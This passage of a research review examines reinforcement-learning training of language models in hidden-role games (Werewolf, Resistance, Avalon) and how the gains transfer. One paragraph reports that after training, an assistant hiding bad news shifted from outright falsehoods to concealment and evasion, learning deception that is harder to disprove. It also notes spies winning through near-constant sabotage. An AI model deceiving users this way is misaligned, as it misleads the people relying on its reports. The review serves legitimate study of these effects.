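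In every evaluation the model filled all the seats on its team, so nobody tested it with unfamiliar partners. During training, however, He and colleagues did vary the partners. A version that controlled its whole team during training did as well in the practised games as one trained in a single seat beside frozen partners, but it won only about 47% of new games. They conclude that single-seat training transfers better. The single-seat runs differed too much from one another to support this, and the ten lighter ones averaged slightly less than 47%. Training one model on both sides at once was clearly worse, because the model collapsed after about 90 updates and produced endless text.

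### What the trained players did differently

He et al. cite better coordination as evidence of social skill. In Werewolves, Seers announced what they had learned in 63% of their speeches, up from 35% after imitation alone, and the villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, up from 35%. In the new games, 64% of the majority side's votes went to a hidden player, up from 47%.

Much of this coordination could come from repeating a teammate. In one game, the Seer said that "Kathleen and Laura are pushing for Shirley to be targeted", and the other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated it word for word. They then voted out Kathleen, who was a werewolf. Near-copies of earlier speeches rose from 19% to 43% of all speeches at 180 updates. Copying the Seer keeps votes from scattering without anyone considering what other players want, but it would be dangerous if a werewolf claimed to be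 the Seer first. Copying can't be the whole explanation, though, because near-copies fell to 24% of speeches at 240 updates while the win rate in practised games kept rising.

Sabotaging almost every mission, which requires no insight into the other players, may also explain a large part of the gain in new games. In Resistance, the model's spies sabotaged 98% of their missions at 180 updates and won 52 of 60 games. At 240 updates, they sabotaged 60% and won 27. The imitation-trained spies had sabotaged 64%, so they probably won at a similar rate. If so, the near-constant sabotage accounts for roughly 25 of the 53 extra wins in new games.

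He and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label remarks in which a player reasoned about what someone else knew or intended. They planned to report such remarks only if the change was large, and they report none.

One change did carry over to a setting far from games. In 290 conversations where an assistant had a reason to hide bad news, the share with outright false statements fell from 62% for the untrained model to 47% after imitation and 31% after 240 updates of reinforcement learning. Concealment and evasion rose from 22% to 27% and then 45%. Reinforcement learning produced a similar shift in the games, where hidden players told fewer known falsehoods and accused more players they knew to be innocent. The model learned to deceive in ways that are harder to disprove, and it did not become more honest during reinforcement learning.

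### Other skills that could carry over

A trained model might win more games because it makes fewer illegal moves. According to *SocialGym* (2026), which describes the software behind these games, a reply that the software can't read counts as doing nothing, so a model that garbles its vote loses it. But fewer illegal moves can't explain what reinforcement learning added, because illegal moves in new games rose from 0.6% to 5.9% at 180 updates. They are also unlikely to explain what Qwen3-4B learned from imitation, which should then have helped in new games as well. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, basic competence at following a game may account for most of the improvement, since imitation raised its win rate in new games by 13 points and reinforcement learning by only 4.

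Better tracking of the game state is harder to rule out as the reason a trained model wins more. An evaluator could pause a game and ask the trained and untrained models who voted for whom, or who has claimed which role. If the trained model answers more accurately, its extra wins may come from keeping better track of votes and claims.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, found a clear sign that general skills can carry over between games. They trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a small version of Hanabi, then tested it on a harder version of each. A model trained on all three improved by 28.7% in the harder poker game and 22.9% in the harder Hanabi. But a model trained only on noughts and crosses also got better at the small Hanabi. Noughts and crosses has no hidden information and no partner, so the model must have learned something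 more general, such as planning ahead or following the required format. The study scored Hanabi with copies of the same model playing together, so the results don't measure how well it plays with unfamiliar partners.

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) finds that improvements from reinforcement learning on written theory-of-mind questions don't extend to different kinds of question. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which also uses written tests, proposes that such training makes models more reliable at reasoning they could already do, without adding new ways to reason. A gain in a new game could likewise come from using an old ability more consistently.

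### Rewarding correct suspicions and persuasion

Wins and losses may be too crude a reward. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained small models from 2024 and 2025 on six hidden-role games, using only the final result as the reward. Progress was erratic. In Werewolf, the trained player's side won about 88% of games at one point but 38% at the end. The model trained by He and colleagues may have learned more steadily because it had first imitated winning play.

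The clearest exception was Avalon's Assassin. A model that always played this role improved steadily, and its messages became shorter. For this role, the result of the game is a fairly direct reward for a single inference about who Merlin is.

Zhang and colleagues therefore rewarded the separate skills. Before acting, a player wrote down whom it suspected and what it wanted others to do. It earned credit for correct suspicions, for votes that followed its wishes, and for events such as the exile of a werewolf. When training targeted only suspicions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. Persuasion improved less consistently. Training a werewolf's ally to steer votes towards a chosen innocent raised its success by 29 points for one model and by 2 for another.

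Without any training, prompting models to write the same notes raised the good side's win rate in Werewolf by 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. With Qwen3-4B, the win rate fell from 21% to 12% when the prompt asked only for the persuasion plan, but rose to 34% when it also asked for suspicions. A plan to persuade others can hurt the good side if the player suspects the wrong people.

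Training on the combined reward had a far larger effect. In nine-player Werewolf, the good side's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95% against the training opponents. The trained good side then played 100 games against each of nine models, winning between 72% (against Kimi K2.5) and 96% (against Qwen3-4B). Zhang and colleagues don't show how the untrained model did against those nine, but if it also won about 10%, most of the gain carried over. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that the majority side's gains persist when the opponent changes.

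However, the trained model played every role on the good side, so its persuasion score partly measured whether copies of the model followed one another. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test the model on any game it hadn't practised.

Raters who didn't know which version had played scored the trained model's games 2.52 out of 5 for overall value and the untrained model's 1.43. Zhang and colleagues call the raters human, but they also check for overlap between "the scalable evaluator" and an opponent, Qwen3.7-Plus, which suggests that a language model gave most of the ratings.

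### A separate model of each opponent

Yu, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *LLM-Based Explicit Models of Opponents for Multi-Agent Games*, tried to improve opponent modelling without training. Their method, EMO, makes a separate series of calls to GPT-4 for each opponent. In a five-player game of Undercover, GPT-4 might guess that player 2 is an ordinary player whose word is "manga", "comic" or "graphic novel". After she describes a medium that tells stories in panels, GPT-4 criticises its own guess and drops "graphic novel". In another call, it compares its guesses about all the opponents. If it has guessed that two of them are undercover, it revises those guesses, because the game has only one undercover player. The agent receives a summary before it acts.

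Yu and colleagues compared EMO, which models each opponent separately, with a version that described all the opponents together. They tested both with five methods of reasoning and what appear to be 100 games for each result. On average, the agent won 37.4% of games as an ordinary player with separate models and 31.8% with a joint one. As the undercover player, it won 43.4% with separate models and 39.4% with a joint one. The difference over all 2,000 games is nearly five percentage points, which is probably not luck. But separate models also require more calls to GPT-4, so some of the benefit may come from extra checking.

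In Avalon, EMO raised the Assassin's accuracy in finding Merlin from 59–71% to 89–92%, depending on the reasoning method. This is more direct evidence of opponent modelling than a win rate, because Merlin gives himself away only by acting on knowledge he shouldn't have. However, the percentages are consistent with as few as 9 to 13 attempts per method. All the players ran on language models, and the GPT-4 version used was from June 2023. A stronger model might already do much of EMO's checking in its own reasoning.

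### Learning to detect deception from worked examples

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write such notes itself. They had language models write the dialogue for nearly all of 250 simplified Avalon games, using 37 tactics such as cherry-picking and reverse accusation. For each round, another model wrote an investigator's notes on what would explain each player's behaviour if they were good and if they were evil, how suspicious they seemed, and what they believed. For strong suspects, the notes also covered what the suspect wanted the investigator to think. In one example, a player hopes an ambiguous failure will delay an accusation.

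Qwen3-8B was trained first to imitate these notes and then by reinforcement learning. An early set of rewards gave credit for filling in every explanation, right or wrong. A revised set gave credit for judging each player's side correctly and for suspecting evil players more than good ones. In the test, the model had to name both evil players and nobody else at the end of each of 25 new games.

| Detector | Correct verdicts |
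|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, asked for notes | 6 of 25 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, asked for notes and tactics | 12 of 25 |
| Trained on notes, early rewards (average of three runs) | 8.3 of 25 |
| Trained on notes, revised rewards (average of three runs) | 16 of 25 |
| Trained on notes and tactics, early rewards | 12 of 25 |
| Trained on notes and tactics, revised rewards | 18 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 25 |
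| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 25 |

The revised rewards made a large difference. Identifying tactics may also have helped, but two extra games could easily be luck. We can't tell whether reasoning about beliefs contributed to the gain, because Saad and colleagues never removed the notes on what players believe, and the rewards check only whether those notes appear where they should, not whether they are correct.

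The 25 games came from the same software as the training games, so Saad and colleagues also tested the detectors on 20 six-player games between people, with special roles such as Merlin. The best detector named the right pair in 7 of the 20. The untrained model did so in 4 games when given the same kind of prompt, but in 8 when asked only for notes.

Every trained version had a higher F1 score over all rounds than the untrained model. The best averaged 0.60, compared with 0.43 to 0.46 without training. But accusing everyone would score 0.57, as it would have in the GRAIL study. The untrained model scored badly partly because it named fewer than two suspects per round on average, although there are always two evil players. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning how many names to give. Saad and colleagues also aim to help agents resist deception, but they ran the detector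 only on finished games, so it never had to act on its predictions.

### How the gain shrinks with distance from training

In these studies, models kept much less of their gain when the test differed more from the training. He and colleagues' model gained 24.4 points from reinforcement learning. It kept 10.8 of them when only the opponent changed, and 5.6 when the game changed as well. For AVCORP, we can compare all eight training runs with the untrained model on the same prompts. Training raised the share of correct verdicts by about 21 points on new games from the same software. On games between people, the share fell by about 2 points, which could be chance.

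The majority side's play held up best against new opponents. Deception held up worst, both in He and colleagues' games and in hide-and-seek. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a hide-and-seek model against a program, and in matches against GPT-5.4 it gained 1.9 points on average as seeker but lost 14.7 on average as hider. A hider has to avoid being predicted, so habits that confuse one opponent can be easy for another to exploit. Training against a changing set of opponents, as the winning In2AI team did in the MindGames competition, should make such habits less useful.

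None of these studies tested a trained agent with unfamiliar partners. An evaluator could do this by having one of He and colleagues' trained villagers play alongside three villagers controlled by other models. If the trained agent's advantage came from repeating whatever the Seer said, it should still vote well when the Seer speaks first, but it would help little when it plays the Seer and has to persuade villagers who don't copy it.
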